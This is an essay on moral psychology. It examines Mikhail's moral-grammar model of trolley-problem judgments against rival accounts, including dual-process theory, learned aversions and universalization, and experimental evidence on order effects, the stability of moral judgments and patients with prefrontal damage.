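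The model also has difficulty with Victor, who throws a switch that drops a large man from a footbridge into the path of the train. Phelan reports that 37% of people permitted this, compared with 10% for the man who pushes. The model forbids both acts, as most people do, but it doesn't explain the 27-point gap. Victor's trunk has two batteries, one fewer than the pusher's, because he never touches the man. Perhaps people object more to three batteries than to two, but the model's rules don't count batteries, since a single one on the trunk is enough to make an act impermissible.

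The model is simple here partly because of how the experiments were designed. Schwind (2017), in *Ethical intuitionism and the linguistic analogy*, points out that participants had to choose between "allowed" and "forbidden", and that Mikhail designed the stories so that moral principles would not conflict. This makes the stories easier to compare, but the results may show only which features of an act matter to people, not how people weigh them against each other. Double effect requires the good to outweigh the bad, which is easy to check when the choice is between five lives and one. To compare one death with fifty broken legs, the model would need a scale of harms.

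### Do people represent acts as trees?

Correct verdicts are only indirect evidence for act trees, because other theories could yield the same verdicts. In *The Mental Representation of Human Action*, Levine, Leslie and Mikhail (2018) looked for evidence using linguistic probes, which are questions about how an event may be described. For example, a probe could use the word "by". "Frank saved the five by throwing the man off the bridge" sounds natural, but "Denise saved the five by hitting the man" sounds wrong, because hitting him did nothing for the five. If people accept and reject descriptions as a tree predicts, the tree probably matches how they understand the act. Researchers can test this without asking for a moral verdict.

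Levine and her co-authors drew trees for two classic dilemmas and tested them with probes in their first study. The answers supported the trees but included some surprises, so they looked for explanations in the next three studies. In the fifth, they applied the method to a less familiar case to show that it could settle disputes about how people represent an act. In the last, they argued that it captures people's representations better than an alternative method. The first result matters most for Mikhail's model because it could have gone against him. But the surprises led to three more studies, which suggests that the match between trees and descriptions is not simple.

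A few years earlier, other psychologists had used "by" and "in order to" probes on double-effect dilemmas and also asked for moral judgments. The answers to the probes did not relate to the judgments as supporters of a moral grammar had predicted. This is compatible with Levine's first study, which tested whether people's descriptions fit the trees, because people may represent acts roughly as Mikhail says and still base their verdicts on something else. But for the model to be descriptively adequate, the verdicts have to come from the trees, and the evidence from these probes counts against that. The psychologists thought the probes might be at fault and called for better ones.

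Another possibility is that the verdict influences the description. *Kill or die moral judgment alters linguistic coding of causality* first examined which verbs people choose to describe the main versions of the trolley problem. Participants preferred sentences like "Adam killed the man" for direct harm and "Adam caused the man to die" for indirect harm, and their choices tracked how wrong they judged the acts to be. Further experiments varied the moral stakes separately from the physical events, by making the victim a person or an animal, or by having the agent save people or objects. The moral stakes affected how people described what happened.

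Mikhail could answer that a verdict may change someone's choice of words without changing the tree. That is plausible, since people choose words partly to blame or excuse, but it would make their words less reliable evidence about the tree. One of his participants, quoted on the lecture slides, was amazed to find that she or he "would throw a switch to kill a person". The participant was probably speaking loosely, since taken literally the phrase means that killing was the purpose of throwing the switch.

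### Programs that apply the rules

Mikhail's rules are explicit enough to program. In *Silicon at the Switch*, Swartz built on this idea with a computational moral grammar for solving trolley problems. Others have worked on double effect alone. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) cites Mikhail's book and expresses the principle in a formal logic, so that a computer can check whether a plan satisfies it.

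Writing such a program is a good way to find gaps in a set of rules, because a computer can't fill them with common sense as a human reader does. It is a weaker test of the psychology. If the programmer enters the act tree by hand, a correct verdict shows only that the rules work on the right tree. The programmer has already decided that hitting the man is a means for Ned and a side effect for Oscar, which leaves little for the program to work out. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) makes a similar point about computational ethics as a whole, where researchers write moral principles as programs. They have to formalise the case as well as the principle, and the paper treats formalising the case as equally difficult.

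Demont has a more fundamental objection to any computational account. No procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever finish, which is known as the halting problem. Demont argues that a rational person who understands a case can always tell that they will be able to judge it, so their knowledge must go beyond any computation. This seems to be a mistake. Although no procedure works for every program, many particular programs certainly finish, including one that goes through a short list of events a fixed number of times. People also don't always reach a verdict when they understand a case.

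### The unfinished conversion rules

The rules that apply to the finished tree are short and clear, but the conversion rules that produce it are the least specified part of the model. Phelan finds some of them unacceptable even as a first draft. His main example is the definition of knowingly bringing something about. As Phelan reports it, a person who does one act knowingly brings about another if the two acts are distinct, the first comes earlier, and the first results in the second. Suppose Sam, who has never played tee-ball, hits his first ball and breaks a neighbour's window. Because the definition leaves out what Sam knew, he meets every condition, yet nobody would say that he knowingly broke the window.

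Mikhail avoids the problem by assuming that the agents in his stories know all the effects of their actions. This is reasonable for the deaths, because the stories present the outcomes as certain. But the assumption has to cover every event in the tree, and Phelan doubts that people see the man on the bridge as knowingly committing a separate battery just by touching his victim. Without that battery, Frank and Victor commit the same number of batteries, and even the tentative explanation of why people judge them differently fails.

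The presumption of good will has also drawn criticism. Mikhail describes the pursuit of good as instinctive, and Demont infers that anyone who sets out to do evil must have defective instincts and so would need treatment more than punishment. People distinguish wickedness from a cognitive defect, and the law punishes them differently. But the presumption is a default for reading a story, which contrary evidence can override. A reader who learns that Denise hates the man on the side track can revise the tree so that his death is her goal. The model lacks an account of how much evidence this takes and of how a reader handles mixed motives.

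In Mikhail's defence, linguists worked out many rules of syntax long before computers could parse ordinary sentences. They drew the structures by hand, as he draws his trees, but they also had ways to check them that didn't depend on the rule being tested. For example, English speakers can say "Joe ate lunch at noon and Frank did so at one", but not "Joe put the book on the table and Frank did so on the shelf", which helps to show that "at noon" is an adjunct and "on the table" a complement. Linguistic probes are an attempt to give moral psychologists similar checks. Until these are reliable, a researcher who gets an unexpected verdict can always redraw the tree instead of giving up the rule, which makes the rules hard to refute.

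### Is the man's death a means?

Frank needs the man's body to stop the train, but he doesn't need the man to die. His plan would still work if the man got up unhurt. So the man's death looks like a side effect, and double effect seems to permit the push after all. The natural reply is that being hit by a train is too close to dying for anyone to intend one and not the other. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and they have never agreed on how close two events must be for this reply to hold.

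Foot discussed the problem in her 1967 article, using the example of cave explorers trapped by rising flood water because a fat man is stuck in the only way out. They have a stick of dynamite. She thought it would be absurd for them to say that they only meant to blow him to pieces and merely foresaw that he would die.

Mikhail's model avoids the problem because it doesn't require the death to be a means. On his slides, the homicide is a side effect in both Frank's tree and Denise's. Frank's act is impermissible because of the batteries. The man can't block the train unless it hits him, and causing it to hit him without his consent is a battery whether or not he dies. The same reasoning applies to the explorers' case, since blowing a man up is also a battery.

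The problem does return on a smaller scale. Frank needs contact between the train and the man, but the contact need not be harmful or unwelcome. A willing and indestructible man would do just as well. Someone defending Frank could therefore say that he intends the contact and only foresees that it will be a battery. One possible answer uses the times in the tree, where each battery happens at the same time as its contact and the homicide happens later. One could say that the contact and the battery are a single event under two descriptions, that the death is a further event, and that a person who intends an event intends everything they know it to be.

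That principle is too strong. A man who knows that he stammers may intend to speak without intending to stammer, even though his speaking and his stammering are the same event. Mikhail needs a narrower principle to connect contact with battery. Still, his version of the problem is the easier one, because it is much harder to believe that Frank doesn't intend to do violence to the man than that he doesn't intend the man's death.

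Because the model relies on battery, it can forbid acts that hardly anyone would condemn. Suppose that a stranger is standing in front of the brake, and that Denise can stop the train only by shoving him aside and bruising his arm. The shove is a harmful contact, he hasn't agreed to it, and it is a means of saving the five, so the rules as stated make it just as impermissible as Frank's push. Mikhail could say that the stranger would have consented if there had been time to explain, or that necessity justifies the shove, so that it is what lawyers call privileged. Either answer would need a definition of consent or privilege that takes into account how small the bruise is and how much depends on the shove. Much of the moral judgment would then go into applying those terms, and less of it into applying double effect.

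### Legal categories in the mind

Mikhail's model needs terms from Anglo-American law, such as battery and privilege, though few of the people who judge trolley stories have studied law. Demont observes that marking a death as a bad effect only describes what happens, without implying what anyone ought to do. Nothing in the tree is forbidden until the last stage, which labels some events as wrongs. Demont asks how people come to have these labels. If the concept of battery is innate, it is hard to imagine what would confirm that a child unconsciously defines it as touching a person without express, implied or hypothetical consent. If people learn the concept, Mikhail needs to explain how.

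Mikhail (2013), in *Any Animal Whatever*, defends the categories by reanalysing experiments by the psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues. They had scanned people's brains while they judged "personal" dilemmas, including the footbridge case, and "impersonal" ones. The personal dilemmas produced more activity in regions associated with emotion, and Greene concluded that emotion drives these judgments. Using legal categories, Mikhail classified 22 of the 25 personal dilemmas as purposeful battery, intentional homicide or both, two as rape or sexual battery, and one as a negligent failure to rescue. Only five of the 19 impersonal dilemmas involved battery, and it was purposeful in only one of those. The rest concerned matters such as fraud, theft, tax evasion, insider trading and environmental policy. In Mikhail's view, people reacted emotionally because they had already recognised a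 serious wrong.

The reanalysis shows that Greene's two sets of dilemmas differ in more than emotional force, but it is weaker evidence that people recognise wrongs by applying legal definitions. The judges and scholars who developed the law of battery presumably had much the same intuitions as everyone else, so we would expect the law to match those intuitions however they arise.

Another question is which definition of battery people are supposed to have in mind. Mikhail's early work used William Prosser's definition from a 1941 textbook, contact with a person that is neither permitted nor privileged. Mikhail later decided that the contact must also be harmful and result from something the agent does, not from a failure to act. He turned to the *Restatements*, influential summaries of American law. The first, from the 1930s, yields five elements: an act, an intention to cause harmful or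 offensive contact, a harmful contact, no consent, and no privilege. The second, from 1965, defines battery by the first three alone. Mikhail explains that the drafters had only moved consent and privilege to separate sections on defences, without changing the law.

He suspects that the mind makes a similar division. It would first detect a harmful battery from the act, the intention and the contact, then consider whether consent or some other justification excuses it. Some other animals might share the first ability, but perhaps only humans have the second. This partly answers Demont, because a researcher can test for the elements one at a time. For example, a young child might object to harmful contact before it can take consent into account.

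Mikhail compares the three basic elements to the action, intention and contact principles in Cushman's experiments. But "contact" in law doesn't require the agent to touch the victim, so Evan, who uses a lever, commits battery just as Frank does. Mikhail can represent Cushman's contact principle only by counting the touch as an extra battery, the step Phelan found implausible.

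## Rival principles that fit the same judgments

Mikhail's model needs act trees, presumed intentions and a legal definition of battery, but some much simpler rules do about as well on the four trolley cases. The first three rules in the table correspond to the three ways Frank's case differs from Denise's, and the fourth is to save as many people as possible. The last column gives the share of people who judged each act permissible in the experiment by Hauser and colleagues.

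| Case | No harm as a means | No harm by personal force | No creating a new threat | Save the most | Permitted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denise | allows | allows | allows | allows | 89% |
| Oscar | allows | allows | allows | allows | 72% |
| Ned | forbids | allows | allows | allows | 56% |
| Frank | forbids | forbids | forbids | allows | 11% |

Frank's case is strong evidence against the principle of saving the most people. The rules about force and new threats both match the majority judgment in all four cases. This is a simple example of underdetermination, since more data on the same cases could not decide between the two rules.

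Only the rule about means predicts that people will judge Ned and Oscar differently. They do, but the share who permitted the act differs by only 16 percentage points, compared with 78 for Denise and Frank. Most women (61%) permitted Ned's act, but only 49% of men did. None of the four rules predicts the 17-point gap between Denise and Oscar. That gap was only 7 points in Klein's replication, but it suggests that details outside these rules can affect judgments about as much as the detail the researchers meant to test.

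The percentages would also fit a mixture of people who follow different rules. Suppose 11% of people favor saving the most lives, 45% object only to personal force, 16% object to harm as a means, and the other 28% forbid what Frank, Ned and Oscar each did. This mixture gives exactly the observed figures for those three cases. A population in which everyone has the same principles and is unsure how to weigh them could also produce those figures.

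### Cases on which the rules disagree

In *Pushing Moral Buttons*, Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) wrote new cases to separate some of these factors. They define personal force as force that the agent's muscles produce and that directly affects the victim. Pushing someone with a pole counts, but shooting someone doesn't, because an explosion supplies the force.

In their first experiment, people in public places in New York and Boston read about Joe, who can stop a trolley with the body of a workman on a footbridge. Each person rated one version of the story on a nine-point scale. Ratings did not differ significantly between pushing the man by hand and pushing him with a pole, or between working a trapdoor from beside him and working it from far away. But people rated pushing him with the pole as less acceptable than working the trapdoor from beside him (d = 0.40). The judgments behind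 the contact principle in Cushman's earlier study may therefore depend on force rather than contact.

A smaller experiment, with 91 people, gave a similar result. In its scenario, five swimmers are drowning, and a speedboat can reach them only if a passenger who can't swim goes overboard. On a scale from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory), pushing the passenger out by hand averaged 2.28, pushing with an oar averaged 2.33, and accelerating so that the passenger tumbled off the back averaged 3.3.

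The researchers also asked people in the footbridge experiment how Joe's plan would probably turn out in real life. Those who expected a worse result than the story described found his act less acceptable. This supports the suspicion that some people judge a more realistic case than the one they read, although they may also have adjusted their expectations to fit their verdicts. Force still had an effect after the analysis controlled for these expectations.

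Another experiment put a man on a narrow footbridge between Joe and the switch that would save the five. The man dies in both versions, but in one Joe knocks him off as a side effect of running for the switch, and in the other Joe has to push him out of the way first.

| What Joe does | No harm as a means | No harm by personal force | No creating a new threat | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes the man into the trolley's path with a pole | forbids | forbids | forbids | about a third accept |
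| Drops him into its path through a trapdoor | forbids | allows | forbids | 59% accept |
| Collides with him on the way to the switch | allows | forbids | forbids | rated much like Ned's and Oscar's cases |
| Pushes him aside to reach the switch | forbids | forbids | forbids | rated lower than the collision |

Each rule conflicts with at least one of these judgments. The rule about means and the rule about new threats both forbid using the trapdoor, which most people accepted. The rule about force and the rule about new threats both forbid the collision, but people found it no worse than cases in which Joe only throws a switch. Greene and colleagues conclude that force matters only when the harm is a means.

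They also conclude that the means distinction may affect people's judgments only in combination with some other factor, such as force. Their own versions of Ned's and Oscar's cases, without the phrase that calls the victim a heavy object, didn't show even a weak difference in the direction that double effect predicts. But in their reanalysis of 19 stories from Cushman's 2006 study, harm as a means scored significantly lower than harm as a side effect, by 1.61 points on a seven-point scale when the agent used personal force and by 0.67 points, also a significant difference, without it. So the means distinction probably has some effect without force, though a much weaker one.

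Even force and means together don't fully explain the ratings. Pushing a man aside was rated about the same as dropping one through a trapdoor, roughly 5 out of 9, although only the push involves personal force. Greene and colleagues suggest that people object to using the man's body to stop the trolley, whereas pushing him aside only clears a path. They may be right, but they added this factor to explain the same results that suggested it, so it needs to be tested on new cases.

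### Emotion and calculation

The rules so far describe which features of an act matter, while Greene's dual-process theory describes how the mind gets from those features to a verdict. It holds that an automatic emotional reaction makes people recoil from violence at close quarters, while a slower, controlled process counts the lives. In Denise's case only the slower process operates, so most people permit her act. In Frank's case the two conflict, and the emotional reaction usually determines the verdict.

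*Action, Outcome, and Value* (Cushman, 2013) reviews the evidence for two processes. For example, drugs that raise serotonin levels make people less willing to sacrifice one person in cases like Frank's, and one experiment found that a distracting second task does too. In an earlier experiment by Greene's group, a second task slowed down the people who chose the sacrifice but not those who refused it. The delay was only about three quarters of a second, and the task didn't change how many people chose each answer. The task may have interfered with settling the conflict rather than with counting lives, so reaction times, like verdicts, can fit more than one theory.

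May mentions a reanalysis of Greene's original data that found the personal nature of the dilemmas had not driven the effects. Greene (2009), in *Dual-process morality and the personal/impersonal distinction*, replied that the critics had merged two claims, one about the two processes and one about the features that trigger them. This defence is fair, but it also means that trolley verdicts alone can do little to refute the theory, because its defenders can replace a failed trigger, such as physical contact, with a better one, such as personal force.

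Cushman thinks the contrast between emotion and reasoning is the wrong one. Someone who saw that five is more than one but didn't care would have no reason to prefer saving five, so the counting process must involve feeling too. And the emotional reaction needs information about who is pushing whom and for what purpose, or it couldn't distinguish Frank's case from Denise's. Greene and colleagues suggest a mechanism that monitors plans and rejects any that use personal force to reach a harmful goal. Such a mechanism would have to examine something very like the trunk of Mikhail's act tree. The two sides therefore disagree more about which features of the act the mind looks for, and what happens once it finds them, than about whether the mind analyses the act.

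### Rules combined with emotion

If an emotional reaction to violence explains why people judge Frank and Denise differently, the difference should disappear when there is no violence. Nichols and Mallon (2006) tested this in *Moral dilemmas and moral rules* with stories about teacups. In both stories, a mother has forbidden her child to break any cups, and a moving toy is about to smash five of them. In one, the child switches a toy train to a side track, where it breaks one cup. In the other, the child stops a toy truck by throwing a cup at it. Hardly anyone is horrified by a broken cup, but in two experiments people still distinguished between these acts much as they distinguish between Denise's and Frank's.

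This is evidence against a purely emotional explanation, but it also poses a problem for a specifically moral grammar. If people apply the same distinction to a rule about teacups that a parent has just made up, the distinction may come from how they interpret rules in general. Mikhail could reply that people extend their moral grammar to household rules, but he would then need evidence that the distinction starts in morality.

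In a third experiment, Nichols and Mallon found that people distinguish between whether an act breaks a moral rule and whether it is wrong all things considered. May describes this kind of case, in which killing one person saves a billion, and says that few people will think the killing wrong, especially if the victim would have died anyway. People can accept that the killing breaks a rule and still approve of it. Asking whether an act is "permissible" doesn't separate these judgments, so two people who answer differently may agree about the rule and disagree only about how much the outcome counts.

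Nichols and Mallon propose that people draw on rules, emotional responses and an assessment of costs and benefits when they judge what is wrong all things considered. In their later chapter *Rules* (2010), they argue that the evidence for emotion's role gives psychologists no good reason to drop rules from the explanation.

### Learned aversions

Cushman's own proposal does not require a stored rule against pushing people. It is based on reinforcement learning, the study of how a person, animal or program learns from rewards and punishments. A model-free learner values each action by how well it has turned out before, so it can treat an action as bad without representing why. A model-based learner predicts the likely results of each action and chooses the one with the best expected outcome.

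Most people have learned since childhood that hitting and pushing lead to tears and punishment, but few have got into trouble for throwing a switch. Frank's act should therefore feel bad even when it would save lives. This would also explain why people judge harmful actions more harshly than harmful omissions, since an omission gives the model-free system no action to evaluate.

Cushman describes an experiment in which people performed pretend violence, such as shooting someone with a fake gun or hitting a plastic doll against a table. Their blood vessels constricted, a sign of aversion, even though they knew that nobody would get hurt. The reaction was stronger than when they watched somebody else do the same things or made similar harmless movements. In other studies, people rated how upset they would be to stab a fellow actor with a fake stage knife, or to see a football player break a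 leg. Their aversion to acts like the fake stabbing strongly predicted how harshly they judged sacrifices in dilemmas like the trolley problem, even with two years between the tasks. Their aversion to seeing people hurt predicted this weakly or not at all.

Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, adds a Pavlovian system, which triggers reflexive avoidance of anything that signals a bad outcome. The three systems each "vote" for an action, and pushing a man gets more votes against it than throwing a switch does. Crockett also explains the means distinction without any rule about means. In what Crockett calls pruning, people thinking through an act's consequences tend to stop at an unpleasant one, and so give less weight to everything on that branch of the decision tree.

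In a made-up example, each life saved counts as +1 and each life lost as −1, so saving five people while losing one is worth 5 − 1 = 4. Suppose that pruning halves the weight of the whole branch on which the death occurs. If the death is a side effect, it has its own branch, and the act is worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. If the death is a means, the rescue lies further along the same branch, and the act is worth only (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 2. People would then prefer harm as a side effect to harm as a means, even though none of their rules includes that distinction.

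The act is still worth more than nothing in both cases, so pruning can't by itself explain why people forbid it in Frank's, and the other votes have to explain that. Crockett also doesn't explain why people don't prune the thought of the five deaths that follow from doing nothing.

Critics have raised broader problems for such theories. People have learned to dislike many actions, such as touching a hot stove, that they don't consider wrong, so moral judgment must involve more than learned dislike. There is also little evidence for a central prediction, that people with different histories of reward and punishment will judge differently. For example, someone who has played rugby for years should presumably object less to Frank's push. And since hardly anyone has pushed a person off a bridge, these theories have to explain where that action's value comes from. Crockett suggests that people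 learn such values by watching others or by imagining the results. Both are plausible, but the more ways there are to acquire a value, the harder it is to predict people's judgments from their experience.

### Weak and strong equivalence

Linguists call two grammars weakly equivalent if they allow exactly the same sentences, and strongly equivalent if they also give each sentence the same structure. For example, in the phrase "old men and women", one grammar might always group "old" with "men", so that only the men are old, while another always groups "men and women" together, so that the women are old too. Both grammars allow the phrase, so asking speakers whether it sounds right can't decide between them, but asking what it means can. Speakers understand it both ways, which suggests that their own grammar is neither of these and allows both groupings.

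A moral theory could likewise give the right verdict on every act through principles that nobody uses. Nichols and Mallon object that the proponents of moral grammar have at best shown that double effect fits people's verdicts, not that it is in their minds or causes those verdicts. Nichols has suggested how people could reach the same verdicts without the principle. They may have a rule against intentional killing, along with a general ability to compare costs and look for less harmful options. The rule would lead them to condemn killing as an end or a means, and the general ability would lead them to condemn killings that are unnecessary or do more harm than good. Together these cover the conditions of double effect, although the general ability isn't specific to morality. In *Reviving Rawls's linguistic analogy inside and out*, a commentary on Hauser's chapter, Mallon accepts that the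 comparison with language is a useful guide to research, but finds no evidence of a specialised moral faculty.

Hauser's baseball player illustrates how a principle can predict behavior without producing it. The equation for a parabola predicts where a successful fielder will end up, but fielders don't appear to solve it, even unconsciously. Studies suggest that they keep adjusting their run so that the ball moves steadily across their field of view. Both methods bring the player to the same spot but by different paths, which is how researchers could tell them apart.

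Martin (2012), in *Against the Linguistic Analogy*, notes that researchers judge whether a theory correctly describes the mental operations largely by how well it fits the data and makes predictions. That is reasonable when competing theories make different predictions, but success on cases where they all agree is no evidence for any one of them over the others. Martin also argues that Mikhail's model fails to account for important patterns, such as people's partiality towards children, relatives and members of their own group. A rule about means and side effects takes no account of who the victim is, which is hard to notice in most trolley stories because everyone in them is a stranger.

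### How further evidence can narrow the field

Defenders of moral grammar can reply that linguists face the same problem and still make progress by comparing what sentences mean, measuring how long people take to read them, and looking for new sentences that rival rules treat differently. Psychologists can do the same by asking how people describe an act, timing their answers, and writing cases like Joe's collision. Such evidence can't prove that only one theory fits, but the theories in this debate do make different predictions. Mikhail's rules imply that Ned's act is worse than Oscar's even with neutral wording, while Cushman's theory implies that upbringing and experience should affect who objects to pushing.

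In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) show how to design such a test. They studied universalization, their term for asking "What if everyone did that?" In their main story, twenty people on holiday are fishing in a lake, and a new hook would let them catch far more. The hook does no harm if fewer than three people use it, but the fish population collapses if more than seven do. John wants to use the hook. The researchers varied how many of the others would also like to use it, while making clear that these others would not.

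The rival theories predict different patterns. If people judge only by actual outcomes or by existing rules, the number of others who are interested shouldn't matter. If they fear that the others will act after all, they should object most when John might tip the balance, and less once the lake is doomed anyway. But if they universalize, they should object whenever the number of interested people is high enough to ruin the lake. The model expresses this as

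P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(n)) + β)),

where n is the number of people who would use the hook if they felt free to, and U is the total benefit to everyone when that many do. The number τ determines how strongly the difference in benefit affects the judgment, and β is a general leaning towards or against approval. People's judgments followed the pattern that universalization predicts, and a further experiment ruled out the possibility that they were only guessing how many others disapproved.

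In a separate study, people accepted "if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad" as a convincing reason in 77% of responses to problems of this type, compared with 20% for "that harmed someone". But they also accepted the first reason in 52% of responses to ordinary harms such as hitting, so their acceptance of it is weaker evidence than the results from the lake.

These judgments are a problem for any theory that looks only at the act and its consequences. John uses the same hook, for the same purpose and with the same effects, whether two or ten other people are interested in using it. His act tree would be identical in both cases, but people's verdicts differ. A moral grammar could include universalization, but it would then need a way to make new rules as well as a set of existing ones. Levine and colleagues don't claim that universalization is the only way people make moral judgments,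 or even the main one. How people universalize also isn't settled. *How do People Universalize?* points out that fully imagining a world in which nobody respects queues would be extremely complex, and compares several shortcuts that people might take.

Perhaps most of these theories are partly right. Cushman, Young and Greene (2010), in *Our multi-system moral psychology*, see an emerging consensus that moral judgment results from distinct systems that interact and compete. This fits the evidence better than any single rule does, but it can fit almost any set of percentages if researchers can choose each system's weight after seeing the results. Levine's model also has two adjustable numbers, τ and β, but the story itself determines that approval should drop between three and seven interested people. Theories with several systems need similar predictions, in which something other than the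 verdicts determines each system's weight.

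## Telling moral competence from errors of performance

Researchers fitted all of these theories to the verdicts people gave, but some verdicts are probably mistakes even by the standards of the person who gave them. A tired reader may miss the heavy object on Oscar's side track, and a nervous one may condemn an act she would permit the next day. If an investigator tries to explain every verdict, the rules will fit these mistakes too. But there must be limits on which verdicts the investigator can dismiss as mistakes, because otherwise no evidence could count against the rules.

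### How linguists set judgments aside

People reject "The cat that the dog that the man fed chased meowed", in which three nouns come before the first verb. Linguists who blame memory can test that explanation without relying on their theory of the grammar. If they are right, the sentence should become easier when there is less to remember. Readers do find such sentences easier when the third noun is replaced by a pronoun, as in "The cat that the dog that I fed chased meowed", even though the structure is the same.

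Memory limits can also make people accept a sentence that the grammar forbids. In "The apartment that the maid who the service had sent over was well decorated", the subject "the maid" has no verb. Edward Gibson and James Thomas found in 1999 that readers rated sentences like this about as highly as complete ones. The same account of memory explains why people accept these sentences and why they reject some grammatical ones, so it is not just a way to dismiss awkward data.

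A moral counterpart would have to identify something that interferes with judgment, show independently that it interferes, and predict which verdicts it affects and how. This is easy for misreadings, which researchers can catch with control questions. It is harder for emotion, because anger at a defendant may distort a juror's verdict, but horror at a murder may be part of how people recognise that it is wrong. Readers can also work out the meaning of the nested sentence with pencil and paper and discover that their first reaction was mistaken. Someone who thinks longer about Frank's push may change her mind, but she has no comparable way to find out which of her two verdicts was mistaken.

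### Rawls's filter

Rawls proposed a general filter for moral judgments in his 1951 article *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, twenty years before he compared ethics with grammar. He would consult only competent judges, people of at least average intelligence who know the ordinary facts of life, reason carefully, recognise their own prejudices and can imagine other people's interests. He would count a judge's verdict as a considered judgment only if the judge risked no punishment for it, did not stand to gain from it, had looked into the facts, had heard everyone concerned and felt certain. Competent judges must also have reached the same verdict on similar cases at other times and places.

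Two further conditions would remove much of the evidence that psychologists now use. Rawls required an actual conflict of interests, not a hypothetical one, which rules out every trolley story. He also required the verdict to be intuitive, meaning that the judge didn't reach it by consciously applying a principle. This excludes the verdict of a philosopher who condemns Ned's act because she accepts double effect. The requirement is sound, because verdicts that people reached by applying a principle don't support it.

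Rawls gave a shorter list in *A Theory of Justice*. He set aside judgments that people make hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain, and kept those most likely to show their moral capacities without distortion. This is close to the linguist's distinction between competence and performance. But it assumes that emotion distorts moral judgments, and psychologists disagree about whether it distorts or produces them. The requirement that judgments be stable is less controversial, and experiments can check whether they meet it.

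### Judgments that change

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that people judge a case differently depending on which cases they have just read. The effect was about as large for professional philosophers as for two comparison groups. In a larger experiment, reported in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they looked for conditions that would reduce the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged a case like Denise's, in which someone diverts a boxcar by throwing a switch. They also judged either a push from a footbridge or a drop through a trapdoor, and the order of the two cases was random. Ratings ran from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

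| Act | Average rating when judged first | Average rating when judged second |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing the man | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Dropping him through a trapdoor | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Throwing the switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |

The order effect for the switch (d = 0.62) was larger than the average difference between pushing and dropping (0.48) or between dropping and switching (0.50). So the order of the stories affected ratings of the switch at least as much as the features whose effects moral psychologists want to explain.

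Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of the case. They took about twice as long as the rest, but their order effects were no smaller. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on trolley problems or said they already had a stable opinion. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% gave both acts the same rating when the switch came first and 56% did when it came second. Investigators therefore can't identify people's competence simply by asking experts or by telling everyone to think harder.

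The ranking of the acts was much steadier than the ratings. Only 2% of participants rated throwing the switch worse than the other act they judged. An investigator could treat the ranking as competence and the size of the gap as performance. But even rankings can depend on the method. *Moral preference reversals*, by Landy, Lemli and colleagues, reports six studies with 719 participants in which the act judged worse could become the one judged better when the researchers asked for the judgments differently. Consumers show a similar pattern when they choose one product but put a higher price on another.

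The principles people endorse can also shift. Double effect treats pushing and dropping alike, because both use the man's body as a means. Yet 60% of the non-philosophers who judged the push endorsed double effect afterwards, compared with 50% of those who judged the drop. The first group may have adopted the principle partly to justify a difference that the push had caused. The 2012 study also found that the order of the stories affected whether philosophers endorsed double effect (62% or 46%), but this result did not replicate in the larger experiment (59% and 62%).

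### Asking the same person again

Like the gap between Ned and Oscar, these order effects are differences between groups. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, point out that such comparisons can't accurately measure how much a change in presentation affects people, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, retested individuals by asking them about the same acts in a series of sacrificial dilemmas three times, with 6 to 8 days between rounds. Some participants' judgments changed between rounds. The researchers found no evidence that this was because such dilemmas are difficult by design, since answers to them were about as stable as answers to other measures of moral judgment, according to a 2022 blog post with the same title as the paper. They also found no evidence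 for two other explanations they tested, and they leave open that some of the changes were measurement error.

Developers of AI tools sometimes survey people about how to allocate scarce medical resources, usually only once per person. This makes sense if people would give the same answers the next day. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues tested this by asking participants which of two patients should receive a kidney and repeating some of the pairs in later sessions. Answers were unstable enough that the researchers warned that a tool built on them might make decisions that conflict with people's moral values.

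A retest shows how often answers change, but not whether a settled view lies behind them. Suppose that a group is evenly divided on a yes-or-no question, and that 20% of people change their answer between one occasion and the next. Perhaps everyone has a settled verdict and slips 11% of the time. Or perhaps 60% of people never slip, while the other 40% have no view and answer at random. A third round doesn't help, because on either account 70% of people will give the same answer all three times. The predictions differ only from the fourth round on:

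| Answers over four rounds | Everyone has a view and sometimes slips | Some people have no view |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 62% | 65% |
| Three of one, one of the other | 32% | 20% |
| Two of each | 6% | 15% |

When a person's answers to the same question change, researchers can recover that person's verdict by asking often enough if the changes are slips, but not if the person has no view.

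### Emotion and the patients

Emotion is the most studied case for testing the boundary between moral competence and performance. The strong version of Hauser's view counts emotion as part of performance, so it predicts that people with damaged emotional circuits will make normal moral judgments.

Koenigs, Young and colleagues, including Hauser, tested this prediction in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (2007). They studied six patients with damage on both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead important for social emotions. The patients generally had normal intelligence and knew the usual moral norms, but they showed little empathy, embarrassment or guilt. They also lacked the usual skin response to disturbing pictures. The researchers compared them with 12 healthy people and 12 people with damage elsewhere in the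 brain.

Every participant answered 50 questions of the form "Would you … in order to …?" In the "personal" scenarios, the act was emotionally disturbing. The researchers called a personal scenario low-conflict if the comparison groups agreed on it almost unanimously, as they did about abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. One high-conflict scenario was smothering a baby to save a number of people.

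| Scenarios | Number | How the patients differed |
|---|---|---|
| Not moral | 18 | no significant difference |
| Impersonal moral | 11 | no significant difference |
| Personal, low conflict | 8 | no difference; the patients rejected every act |
| Personal, high conflict | 13 | more likely to endorse the act |

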